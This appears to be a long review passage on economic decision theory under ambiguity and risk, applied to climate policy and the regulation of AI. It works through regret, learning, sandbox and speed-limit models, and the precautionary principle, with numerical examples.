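Millner, Dietz and Heal (2013), in *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, applied the smooth ambiguity model to cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Write *W_p*(*a*) for expected welfare under climate model *p* when society makes cuts of size *a*, and *W′_p*(*a*) for the gain from cutting slightly more. The best policy is the one at which

the sum, over all *p*, of *μ*(*p*) × *φ′*(*W_p*(*a*)) × *W′_p*(*a*) = 0.

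A planner who is neutral to ambiguity has a constant *φ′* and so weights each model by its plausibility. An ambiguity-averse planner has a *φ′* that is larger when welfare is low, and so gives more weight to the bleaker models. Ambiguity aversion therefore calls for larger cuts if further cuts help most under the bleaker models, and smaller cuts if they help least under those models.

The same condition applies to AI. Suppose a regulator considers two models equally plausible. In one, AI is safe, welfare is 100, and a slightly stricter rule would lower it by 1. In the other, AI is dangerous, welfare is 60, and the stricter rule would raise it by 1. An ambiguity-neutral regulator is indifferent, but an ambiguity-averse one who gives the bleaker model a weight of 60% gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 from the stricter rule. Now suppose instead that the bleaker model has a severe pandemic, in which the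 stricter rule would delay new medicines and lower welfare by 1, while in the other model it would raise welfare by 1. The same ambiguity-averse regulator now loses 0.2 from the stricter rule.

Climate change usually resembles the first case, since strong warming lowers welfare and makes emission cuts more valuable. Millner and his co-authors put several scientific estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide into DICE, a standard model of the climate and the economy. The value of cutting emissions rose with ambiguity aversion, in some plausible cases by a great deal. They compared policies fixed in advance, so this result doesn't show how large the best cuts would be.

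Aversion to ordinary risk can also raise or lower the estimated cost of emitting a tonne of carbon. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) reviews versions of DICE that include random shocks. More risk aversion always raises the estimate when the risk is that warming triggers an irreversible change, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. When the risk is to long-run economic growth, it can lower the estimate, depending on how willing people are to shift consumption over time. This can happen because damage in these models is proportional to output, so emission cuts save the most money in futures where people are already rich.

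### One hundred climate models

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, used regret instead of the smooth model. They combined published assumptions about population and growth, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming into 100 models. They worked out the best path of emission cuts for each model, then tested each of these 100 policies in every model and chose the one with the smallest maximum regret.

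That policy ends net carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. About 80% of the candidates do so later, and 30% only after 2100. Peak warming under the chosen policy averages 2.2°C and never exceeds 2.6°C in any of the 100 models. Across all combinations of policy and model, peak warming averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C. When Rennels and colleagues instead gave every model equal weight and maximized average welfare, the best policy reached zero emissions nearly thirty years later.

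The strictness arises because emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon causes four times as much regret on average as emitting that much too little, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as high. The worst cases come from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth. Economists disagree about whether it does, so the strictness depends heavily on the decision to include those models.

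Some of the thirty-year difference may come from the list of candidate policies or the way the researchers measured regret, rather than from aversion to regret. Choosing the policy with the smallest average regret also led to zero emissions in 2050. If regret and welfare are in the same units, minimizing average regret is equivalent to maximizing average welfare, because average regret is then a fixed number minus average welfare. But the equal-weight policy could follow any path, while the researchers applied the regret rules only to the 100 candidates.

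### Precaution when people expect to learn

Regulators often expect to know more later, which seems an obvious reason to be careful in the meantime. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible choice has a hidden disadvantage, because it removes the option of responding to new information. For example, flooding a valley to make a reservoir can't be undone, while a valley left wild this year can still be flooded next year.

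Most decisions about pollution are less stark, since people can partly make up for high emissions now by emitting less later. Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich (2000), in *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility*, asked when the prospect of better science should make society more careful today. They found that the answer depends on people's risk aversion and their prudence, which measures how much more they save when the future becomes riskier. Expected learning justifies more precaution only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. In the most common family of utility functions, which have constant relative risk aversion *γ*, this means *γ* must be below 1.

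The reason is that learning has two opposite effects. It makes what society holds back today more useful, because people will know better how to use it. It also makes people in the future better off, so there is less need to hold anything back. Suppose there is a 50% chance that news doubles the value of society's reserves and a 50% chance that nothing changes. The value of adding a little to the reserves is then multiplied by (1 + 2^(1−*γ*))/2, which is 1.21 when *γ* is 0.5, exactly 1 when *γ* is 1, and 0.75 when *γ* is 2.

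Economists often use values of *γ* for which the condition fails. In a survey Cai reports, the experts' median value was 1 and their mean was 1.35, and the 2016 version of DICE uses 1.45. With such values, a regulator who expects science to improve has a reason to be slightly less careful now, unless the harm is irreversible in the way the flooded valley is. Gollier and his co-authors used ordinary probabilities and represented scientific uncertainty by how far people expect their probabilities to move, so their result concerns learning rather than ambiguity aversion.

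### AI harms that come to light with time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modelled an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to AI. AI is more productive and improves faster, but it has a probability *μ* of proving to have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster arrives at a rate *λ* per year, and each sector that uses AI has a probability *η* of being unable to switch back. They suggest, for example, that schools may be unable to remove chatbots even after finding that chatbots harm learning.

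A sector should adopt AI when

*αQ_N* − *Q_O* > *μλη* × [*Q_O*/(*ρ* − *g_O*) + (*δ* − *α*)*Q_N*/(*ρ* − *g_N*)].

The left side is the extra output from AI now, where *Q_N* and *Q_O* are the quality of the new and old technologies and *α* is how well AI suits the sector. The right side is the yearly chance of a disaster that traps the sector, multiplied by the loss it would cause. That loss includes the old technology's output and the amount by which the damage, *δQ_N*, exceeds what AI produces. The discount rate is *ρ*, and the two technologies improve at rates *g_N* and *g_O*.

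Every year without a disaster lowers *μ*. Suppose *μ* starts at 20%, *λ* is 0.1, *η* is one half and the discount rate is 5%. AI produces 50% more than the old technology and improves by 3% a year, while the old technology improves by 1%. A sector where the damage would be one and a half times AI's output should adopt AI after a little under two years. A sector where the damage would be three times AI's output should wait about ten and a half years, by which time *μ* has fallen to 8%. The best policy is therefore to adopt AI gradually, starting in the sectors where it could do least harm.

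Faster progress can justify a longer wait. If AI improved by 4% a year instead of 3%, the more dangerous sector should wait nearly fifteen years. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that more capable AI would do more damage. Also, when the benefits grow at nearly the discount rate, most of their value lies in the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses little of it.

In this model, companies would adopt AI too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Sector-specific taxes could correct this. If such taxes are impractical, the regulator can improve the outcome by keeping AI out of the most dangerous sectors until *μ* is low enough.

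The planner in this model assigns a single probability to disaster and is risk-neutral. Delay is optimal because of irreversibility and the assumption that the planner learns about the danger over time, however few sectors use AI. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption.

### AI harms that come to light through use

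*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) reverses that assumption. Its model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so there is no learning without adoption.

Suppose full adoption brings 1 unit of benefit per period but also does 4 units of damage per period if AI is harmful, and society values the second period at 90% of the first. The best policy then depends on the initial probability that AI is harmful.

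| Situation | Adopt fully | Adopt partly | Do not adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can learn about the harm | Below 25% | – | Above 25% |
| Use reveals harm, and adoption is reversible | Below 39% | – | Above 39% |
| Use reveals harm, and adoption is irreversible | Below 15% | 15–29% | Above 29% |

If adoption is reversible, society should adopt AI even when the probability that it is harmful is 35%. Society expects to lose 0.4 units in the first period, but it then learns whether AI is harmful and can either keep the benefits or stop. If adoption is irreversible and the probability of harm is below 25%, society should be more careful than it would be if learning were impossible, because it could not undo adoption if AI proved harmful. At a probability of 20%, the best policy is to adopt AI in about 69% of the economy. Just above 25%, some adoption is still worthwhile for the information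 it provides.

Gans had in mind harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which society can notice and survive. His argument does not apply to a catastrophe that comes without clear warning. It also depends on people being able to stop using AI, so measures that make it easier to stop would strengthen the case for fast adoption.

Neither Gans nor Acemoglu and Lensman included ambiguity, but it is easy to add to the reversible case. Suppose credible estimates of the probability of harm run from 10% to 50%. Adoption is worth 1.41 units at 10% and −0.55 at 50%. A regulator who judges each option by its worst case refuses AI, and so never gets the evidence that would have narrowed the range. A regulator who minimizes the largest regret allows it, because refusal could forgo 1.41 units while adoption could lose only 0.55. If adoption is irreversible and the choice is between full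 adoption now and none at all, adoption is worth 1.14 units at 10% and −1.90 at 50%, and both regulators refuse. The effect of ambiguity aversion therefore depends, even within one model, on the decision rule and on whether adoption is reversible.

### Developers who are more optimistic than society

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies disagreement between a developer and the rest of society. The usual economic remedy for pollution is a Pigouvian tax, which makes the polluter pay for the harm. In the paper's model, this tax works if everyone has the same beliefs, but it fails when the developer is more optimistic than society. Suppose an AI system brings 10 units of benefit per user, and society expects it to do 15 units of harm while the developer expects 4. If the developer has to pay for all the harm that occurs, it expects a profit of 6 and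 releases the system, while society expects a loss of 5.

The regulator could raise the tax to correct for the developer's optimism, but it would first need to know how optimistic the developer was. An optimistic developer would owe more, so it would pretend to be worried. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend limits on the number of users, which the regulator can set without knowing what the developer believes. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows a full release at once. Otherwise it requires a test on a limited number of people, then approves or withdraws the system based on the results.

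The best size for the test balances the harm to the people in it against the value of the information to everyone else. Suppose 100 million people might use the system. A test on one million people would certainly reveal how harmful it is, and a test on 250,000 would have a 50% chance of doing so. For society, the expected net loss is 10 units for each person in the test, and the information is worth 0.1 units per potential user. The best test then includes 250,000 people. A developer who thought the information was twice as valuable relative to the expected loss would want to test on the full million, so the regulator has to set a maximum.

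Guerreiro and colleagues write that when they first presented the idea, many people found it implausible that a company would limit a release to learn about the risks to society. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026 as a real case. In their model, an unregulated developer may also run such tests, but it tests on too many people and later releases some systems that society would withdraw.

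The recommendation depends on whether the regulator can reverse a release. If it can't, the test has no value, and the best policy is to allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the others. Guerreiro and colleagues also judge every outcome by society's beliefs, but if the optimistic developer is right, the required test delays a useful product. The two sides disagree, but each has a single probability distribution and trusts it completely, so nobody in the model faces ambiguity.

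### Guarding against how a company learns

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024, revised November 2025) models regulation under ambiguity. A company develops a technology that is either beneficial or harmful, and it can't undo what it has developed. The company is less cautious than the regulator, perhaps because it would gain more from success or because others would bear much of the harm. It also learns more than the regulator as development proceeds. The regulator has no probabilities for what the company will learn or for how much less cautious it is, so it looks for the rule whose worst-case result is best.

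The resulting rule is an adaptive sandbox. The company pays no extra tax for developing the technology further, but it may not go past a set limit. The regulator sets the limit where it would stop if it were developing the technology itself with only its own information, and moves it as it learns more.

The proof has two steps. First, the company might know only what the regulator knows. In that case no rule can do better than the regulator's own choice of when to stop, so that is the most any rule can guarantee. Second, the sandbox guarantees at least this much however the company learns. If the company goes all the way to the limit, the result is what the regulator would have chosen. If it stops earlier, it must have learned something discouraging. The regulator is more cautious than the company and would also have wanted to stop had it known the same thing, so the early stop is an improvement.

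Subsidies inside the sandbox would weaken this effect, because a company that earned money by continuing might ignore bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that other rules can match the sandbox's guarantee. But among rules that do not switch back and forth between rewarding and penalizing development, the sandbox does at least as well as each of these alternatives in every case, and better in some. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the sandbox later, whereas the alternatives reward the company for reaching the limit, and at some point a regulator would want to withdraw that reward.

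### How the absence of disaster misleads

The hard limit protects society against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism", where a company becomes more confident for good reasons but not confident enough for society to want it to continue.

Suppose a company can expand an AI system in five steps. Each step brings society 1 unit of benefit if the system is safe. If the system is dangerous, the first step eventually does 6 units of harm and each later step does twice as much as the one before. The company counts all the benefits but only half the harm. Everyone initially puts the chance that the system is dangerous at 10%. If it is dangerous, an accident may reveal this before the third, fourth or fifth step, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 50% respectively, and the company then stops.

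| Step | Harm if dangerous | Chance of danger if no accident so far | Company's expected gain from the step | Society's expected gain from the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 12 | 10% | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 24 | 7.7% | 0 | −0.9 |
| 4 | 48 | 4.0% | 0 | −0.9 |
| 5 | 96 | 2.0% | 0 | −0.9 |

The gains are what each side expects at the outset, allowing for the chance that the company stops before reaching the step. By the fifth step, the company can truthfully report that the chance of danger has fallen from 10% to 2%, but the possible harm has grown sixteenfold, so the safety record does not justify the step. At each step the company is just confident enough to continue, while society's expected losses grow by 0.9.

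A limit of one step prevents all these losses and leaves society with an expected gain of 0.3. If the company could take all five steps, society's expected loss would be 2.7. Society would do better if the company learned nothing, because the company would then stop after the second step, where society breaks even. Koh and Sanguanmoo conclude that AI companies' frequent promise to learn from experience gives little reassurance without a firm limit.

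A tax protects society less well. A charge of 0.35 units per step would persuade the company to stop after the first step if it learned nothing more. But slightly more good news would persuade it to continue, and society could still lose between 0.2 and 0.3 units on each further step. A charge of 0.5 would prevent such losses, but only because this company counts half the harm. A company that counted a quarter of the harm would still take steps with an expected loss to society.

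Small differences in a company's caution can greatly change society's worst-case loss. In one of Koh and Sanguanmoo's examples, the regulator has a risk aversion of 2 and uses a tax but no hard limit. As the technology becomes more powerful, the worst-case loss levels off if the company's risk aversion is 1.6 but grows without bound if it is 1.4.

### What the sandbox still requires

Koh and Sanguanmoo mention that AI forecasters at the 25th and 75th percentiles differ by a factor of about 100, but the regulator and the company in their model start with the same probability of harm. The ambiguity concerns only what the company will learn and what it wants. The regulator still needs a single probability to set the limit. In the five-step example, the limit is one step at 10%, but it would be two steps at 5% and zero at 20%.

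A regulator with a range of probabilities could set the limit by the worst case in the range or by minimax regret, but choosing between them would raise the same disagreements over decision rules again. The case for having a limit is therefore stronger than the case for any particular limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo make a similar point, and accept that regulators may set limits too strictly or too loosely.

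The sandbox does harm when a company knows that its product is safe but cannot prove it, because the regulator can't tell this company from one that is only weakly optimistic and stops both. The harm is small if the regulator learns quickly, as in drug trials, where each phase produces clear evidence and the regulator can soon raise the limit. For AI, where people disagree about what they will learn from the next generation of models, the regulator may have to pay for its own research.

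The result also assumes that the company is less cautious than society. A company that feared lawsuits more than society feared the harm might stop too early, and a zero tax would not encourage it to continue. Finally, the regulator must be able to measure how far the company has gone and enforce the limit. A limit on the number of users is fairly easy to check, but a limit on a system's capabilities is much harder to define.

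### Limits on speed

The sandbox model leaves out the passage of time, so learning comes only from developing the technology further. A follow-up, *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), combines two ways of learning that were studied separately by Gans and by Acemoglu and Lensman. Companies and regulators can learn by expanding a technology, which is risky because they can't undo the expansion, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. In this model, the rule with the best worst-case guarantee is a speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may advance in each period. The regulator adjusts the cap in response to news from either source. When the number of possible technology levels is finite, the speed limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never be tempted to change.

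The five-step example shows how a speed limit can arise. Suppose that nobody learns anything from expansion, but that each year of laboratory research has a 50% chance of exposing the danger if there is one. Society discounts the future by 10% a year. Taking the first step immediately is worth 0.3 units. Waiting two years and proceeding only if research has exposed no danger raises the value expected at the start to 0.75, or 0.61 after discounting, and any longer wait is worth less. The same calculation gives a best wait of three years for the second step and four for the third. The best plan is to wait two years and then allow one step a year, stopping for good if research exposes a danger.

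Waiting may also give people time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if a harmful technology can become beneficial over time, as long as this is no easier at a larger scale. They do not say how fast AI should advance. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models was premature in hindsight, because people had learned a great deal from more powerful systems, which had not caused significant harm. By their own account of weak optimism, such a record should reassure people only if the possible harm from the next step has not grown faster than people's confidence.

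### Computing power for safety research

Limiting the speed of AI development is useful only if somebody uses the extra time well. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and services for customers. At full speed, these receive 50%, 5% and 45%, and the company takes 18 months to go from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms the best human experts. A regulator wants more safety research and has to decide whether the computing power for it should come from customers or from capability research.

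Taking computing power from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. But it also prolongs the dangerous period and delays the day when computing power no longer needed for capability research can serve customers. It sacrifices less than taking computing power from customers if they would receive less than about 63.5% of the total after that day, and more if they would receive a larger share. The comparison also depends on how computing power is divided before that day. One leading company's accounts for 2026 indicate that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to purposes other than paying customers. Gan calculates that with so large a share in research, slowing capability research would sacrifice less regardless of the share customers received later.

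Most of this analysis minimizes a single probability of catastrophe, which Gan takes from a scenario and does not present as an estimate. If the probability at full speed is 75%, the best tested plan that takes computing power only from customers reduces it to 51%. If it is 25%, the same approach reduces it to 14%. In both cases the total hazard (the danger summed over the whole period) falls by nearly half, and the 63.5% threshold does not change. People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe could therefore agree on where the computing power should come from, so the regulator does not need a rule for ambiguity to make that decision.

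Ambiguity about how well safety research works matters more. Gan considers a regulator who must commit to fixed shares of computing power before learning this, and who chooses them by minimax regret. In the cases he tested, the regulator loses little by committing early instead of waiting, unless safety research also makes AI more capable. The regulator then does not know how large a loss any given division of computing power will cause. The conclusion therefore depends on whether safety research has this effect and on the range of cases tested. A regulator would also have to be able to tell the two kinds of research apart.

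### Rules that companies cannot get around

Even a well-chosen rule fails if companies can evade it. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines which rules a regulator can enforce when it sees only an AI system's results on a limited number of tests. In the proposed scheme, a company pays an entry fee and chooses a licence that sets how much it may charge, depending on the test results. The regulator wants every company that breaks the rule to expect a loss and stay out, and every company that follows it to expect a profit.

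They prove that this is possible only if the systems that break the rule form a credal set, a closed set of probability distributions that includes every mixture of its members. Maxmin expected utility uses similar sets of priors, but the distributions here describe how a system performs on tests, not what the regulator believes about the chance of harm. The result also does not depend on the regulator's attitude to ambiguity.

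A checklist can fail the condition. Suppose a rule caps the error rate at 10% on medical questions and 10% on legal ones. One system has error rates of 2% and 16%, and another has 16% and 2%, so both break the rule. A company that sends each question to one of the two at random has an error rate of 9% on both subjects, so it complies without improving either system. The regulator can't design licences that exclude both systems but admit the mixture, because a licence's expected payment for the mixture is the average of its expected payments for the two systems. If neither system can make a profit, the mixture can't either.

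The mixture arguably deserves to pass, since its users get fewer than 10% wrong answers on either subject, but the regulator would then have to admit at least one of the bad systems as well. If the regulator would rather keep both out, Singh and colleagues suggest extending the ban to every mixture of systems that break the rule, though this would also exclude some companies that comply. Alternatively, the regulator can replace the checklist with a single requirement that meets the condition, such as a 10% limit on the average error rate across the two subjects. That limit would admit both of the lopsided systems, whose averages are 9%.

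## The case for and against precaution

Outside economics, people usually debate limits on uncertain technologies using the precautionary principle, a family of rules for what to do when scientists don't yet know whether something is dangerous. The mildest rules only stop governments from using doubt as an excuse to delay protective measures, while the strictest would forbid almost any new AI system. Ambiguity aversion can support precautions, but whether it supports a ban depends on whether refusing a system is itself safe.

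### What the principle requires

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). The guidelines in the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) give officials more discretion. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, compares the Rio version with two stricter ones: the Wingspread Statement, which 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists signed in 1998, and a "super-strong" wording from 2002.

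| Version | Trigger | What follows | Who must prove their case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | A threat of serious or irreversible damage | Uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures | Not stated |
| European Commission | A potential risk that scientists have evaluated but cannot settle | Officials decide whether to act, and any measures must be proportionate and open to review | Depends on the case |
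| Wingspread Statement | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Officials should take precautions | Whoever proposes the activity |
| Super-strong form | A risk of significant damage whose nature or likelihood is uncertain | The activity stops until evidence shows that the damage will not occur | Whoever proposes the activity |

*Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak, 2019) distinguishes a weak form of the precautionary principle, in which a lack of certainty is no reason to avoid precautions, from a strong form, in which it is a reason to take them.

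A regulator can follow the weak form without any aversion to ambiguity. A regulator who averages the two experts' estimates to 1.05% isn't certain that a catastrophe will happen, but will still adopt any precaution whose expected benefit exceeds its cost. The super-strong form would require the same regulator to refuse both the full and the staged release, even if both experts put the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, because no company could show that the damage will not occur.

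The European Commission takes a middle position. It accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response, but it rejects the aim of zero risk and considers funding research, or even doing nothing, legitimate. Officials must compare the drawbacks of acting with those of not acting, though health takes priority over economic interests. They must also consider the views of a minority of scientists if those scientists are credible. An AI regulator who followed this advice could not ignore the expert who said 2% just because most others said 0.1%, but how much weight to give that expert would remain a political decision.

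The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2015) reports that most experts think the precautionary principle requires neither bans nor a reversed burden of proof. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) questions whether it makes sense to rank versions of the principle by strength. The European Commission's guidelines, for example, require a good deal of scientific work before officials act but allow them to take strong measures.

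*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI because alarm among so many leading experts is enough for the danger to meet the Rio Declaration's threshold of "serious or irreversible damage". It compares the situation with that of small island states, which invoked the precautionary principle in the climate negotiations of the 1990s, when climate science was less settled than it is now. The Declaration concerns the environment, but even if governments extended it to AI, they would have to show that a particular measure was cost-effective. A duty to report accidents might easily pass that test, but a ban needs a further argument.

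### Rawls's three conditions

The usual philosophical argument for stronger precautions relies on the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is cruder than maxmin expected utility because it ignores probabilities altogether. In the two-expert example, the worst outcomes are −1,500 for release, −600 for staging and 0 for refusal, so a regulator who uses maximin refuses however unlikely the catastrophe is.

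John Rawls, who used the rule in his theory of justice, thought it suitable only in special circumstances. As Sunstein recounts, Rawls listed three conditions:

- The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
- The chooser cares very little about gaining more than the minimum that the rule guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a version of the precautionary principle. In his example, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knew that the bullet was extremely unlikely might choose A, but someone who had no idea how likely it was, and who didn't much need the extra $50, would be foolhardy to choose A.

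Gardiner adds that the threat must be "realistic". Without this requirement, anyone could block a technology by imagining a disaster. Other philosophers agree, and Hopster lists several names for the idea, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement". Sunstein finds this puzzling, because dismissing a threat as unrealistic already involves judging its probability. Both experts in the example describe a realistic threat if "realistic" means a probability above one in a million, but only one of them does if it means a probability above 1%.

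A regulator could avoid some of this difficulty by asking whether anyone can describe how the disaster would happen and point to evidence for each step. The precedents Tokson cites, such as AI systems that have pursued the wrong goal and species that humans have wiped out, are more useful here than for calculating a probability, because they can show that a threat isn't fanciful but not how likely it is.

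### How well AI fits

AI partly meets the condition that reliable probabilities are missing. Forecasters disagree enormously about how likely an AI catastrophe is, but they have much better evidence about cybercrime. Sunstein thinks regulators can usually give at least a range for a probability. This matters because economists have long objected that maximin makes sense only for people who are infinitely risk-averse. Sunstein replies that the objection fails when there are no probabilities, but accepts that it has force when people know the chance of the worst outcome is small, for instance between 0.02% and 0.05%.

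Some AI systems clearly meet the condition about unacceptable outcomes because they could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of control, though a faulty traffic-light system would not. Maximin gives no reason to prefer the cautious option unless that option is also free of comparably terrible outcomes.

The hardest condition to satisfy is that people "care very little" about the gains they forgo. A patient with an incurable disease, for example, cares about a system that might find a cure. Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He makes the same point about genetically modified food, which could provide cheap nutrition to people in extreme poverty.

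Gardiner applied the condition more loosely to climate change, arguing that the cost of stabilizing emissions, though large, was manageable and small compared with the possible damage. AI seems to meet this looser condition, since release would bring 20 units and a catastrophe would lose 1,500, but that comparison leaves out how likely each result is. On the first expert's figure, release has an expected benefit of 19.98 units and an expected harm of only 1.5, so the gain can still be the main consideration even though it is tiny compared with the worst loss.

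Whether AI satisfies the condition therefore depends on the precaution. Two more months of testing would usually sacrifice little of a system's benefits, while a permanent ban would sacrifice all of them. Rawls's argument is thus strongest for precautions that sacrifice little, which are easy to justify without it. Sunstein calls the argument trivial in such cases, because anyone would pay $1 to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe. People disagree about precautions that sacrifice a lot.

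Earlier uses of the argument are a reason to apply it carefully. Gardiner thought it worked well for genetically modified crops, and the philosopher Jon Elster applied it to nuclear power in 1983. Sunstein finds both examples badly out of date. Elster had also dismissed sun, wind and water as only side options for producing energy. This was an unstated judgment of probability, although the argument was meant for people who had no probabilities to use. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, estimate that excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution.

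Maximin can also use up money needed for other dangers. Sunstein imagines a society facing many potential catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many hazards that are very bad but not catastrophic, some of them 90% likely. Under maximin, the society may spend everything on the first potential catastrophe and have nothing left for a hazard that is very likely to occur.

### When refusal is also a gamble

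Sunstein warns that precautions can create risks of their own. This objection is especially hard for defenders of bans to answer, because even the most cautious regulator has to take it seriously. The two-expert example has so far left out these risks by assuming that refusal is always worth 0.

Suppose instead that the AI system would prevent a pandemic that would otherwise cause a loss of 1,000 units, and that nobody can narrow the chance of this pandemic further than between 0% and 0.5%. Refusal is then worth between −5 and 0. For simplicity, suppose also that a staged release would prevent the pandemic as well as a full release would, and that the values of both are otherwise the same as before.

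| Option | Highest expected value | Lowest expected value | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 18.48 | −10.40 | −1,500 |
| Staged release | 9.39 | −2.20 | −600 |
| Refusal | 0 | −5.00 | −1,000 |

A regulator who uses maxmin expected utility now stages the release, because that option has the highest lowest expected value, −2.20. Someone who looks only at worst outcomes also stages it. If a staged release had only half the chance of preventing the pandemic, its lowest expected value would be −4.70, and the maxmin regulator would still narrowly prefer it to refusal.

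Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, proposes an "α-precautionary principle" based on alpha-maxmin, a rule that takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. He wants officials to choose a plausible best case, a plausible worst case and a degree of pessimism, because politicians and the public can understand and debate all three. In the original example, a sufficiently pessimistic regulator refused the system. Here, staging is better than refusal in both the best and worst cases, so no degree of pessimism leads to a ban.

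Ambiguity aversion still changes the decision, because a regulator who gave the experts equal weight and did not mind ambiguity would choose full release. The averse regulator gives up some expected benefit for the protection of a staged release. If the loss from refusal could not exceed 2 units, the maxmin regulator would go back to refusing. Officials therefore need to examine the dangers of refusal as carefully as the dangers of release.

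A common argument for precaution is that extinction is an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that the benefits of AI may be just as "infinite", since it could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They add that restrictions in democracies may not reduce the danger if authoritarian states continue the research. These points show only that releasing a system could make humanity safer. If a system has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction and reduces the chance from other causes from 0.3% to 0.25%, releasing it raises the total from 0.3% to about 0.35%. Calling both outcomes infinite doesn't help the regulator, who still has to compare two small and disputed probabilities.

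### Caution without ambiguity aversion

Some philosophers think ambiguity aversion is the wrong basis for precaution. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk-avoidance, which means giving more weight to worse outcomes even when the odds are known, supports the precautionary principle better.

Buchak makes this idea precise. In one version of her rule, a person starts from the worst outcome and adds the gain from doing better, multiplied by the square of its probability instead of the probability itself. If everyone agreed that the chance of catastrophe was exactly 1.05%, release would be worth −1,500 + 0.9895² × 1,520 = −11.75 and staging −2.74, so the regulator would refuse. Better outcomes still count, since release would have a positive value if its benefit were above 32 units instead of 20.

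Buchak also argues that when we decide for people whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should presume they are as cautious as a reasonable person can be. She has in mind future people, who would suffer most from climate disaster. The presumption is harder to apply to AI, because the people exposed to its dangers may also need the medicines it helps develop.

### Break-even analysis

In break-even analysis, regulators find the point at which a measure's benefits would equal its cost, then check whether all the plausible figures lie on one side of it. In one of Sunstein's examples, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, so it passes the test without regulators having to assign probabilities.

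Breakeven analysis fails when the plausible figures lie on both sides of the breakeven point. A technology that brings $900 million in benefits and could do $900 billion of harm breaks even at a 0.1% chance of harm, but that doesn't help someone who can't say whether the chance is higher or lower. In Sunstein's hardest example, costs and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion or more, and nobody can assign probabilities to any of the figures.

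In the original two-expert example, release breaks even with refusal at a 1.32% chance of catastrophe. Estimates of 0.1% and 1% would both favor release, but with estimates of 0.1% and 2%, the higher one would favor refusal. The calculation still helps in deciding what to study. Evidence that ruled out every probability above 1.3% would settle the choice, while evidence that raised the bottom of the range from 0.1% to 0.5% would not.

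Sunstein also recommends comparing the sizes of the best and worst cases. If allowing a technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million, maximin favours a ban, but most regulators could accept that loss for the chance of the gain. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and little is lost by rejecting that option. He supports strong protection against genuine catastrophes of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he accepts that this may mean too many precautions. Accepting excess precautions is reasonable if they only waste money, but not if they could cause a catastrophe themselves.

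### False alarms and missed harms

Opponents of precaution sometimes appeal to an "innovation principle". Under the mild version, which a European industry group has promoted since 2013, governments should fully assess how new rules would affect innovation. Under the strong version, they should permit a technology unless somebody makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm.

Kaivanto argues that the mild versions of the two principles are compatible, because both require officials to weigh the consequences of blocking a harmless system and of allowing a dangerous one. The strong versions conflict because each treats a different one of these mistakes as unjustifiable, whatever the benefit.

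He uses signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers apply to decisions based on imperfect tests. A regulator should block a system when the test result is more likely to come from a dangerous system than from a safe one by a factor of at least

(chance it is safe ÷ chance it is dangerous) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed harm).

If the regulator must choose between full release and refusal, a false alarm causes a loss of 20 units and a missed harm a loss of 1,500. At a 0.1% chance of danger, the regulator should block the system only if the result is at least 13 times as likely to come from a dangerous system as from a safe one. At a 2% chance, this threshold falls to 0.65, so the regulator should block the system unless the result clearly points towards safety.

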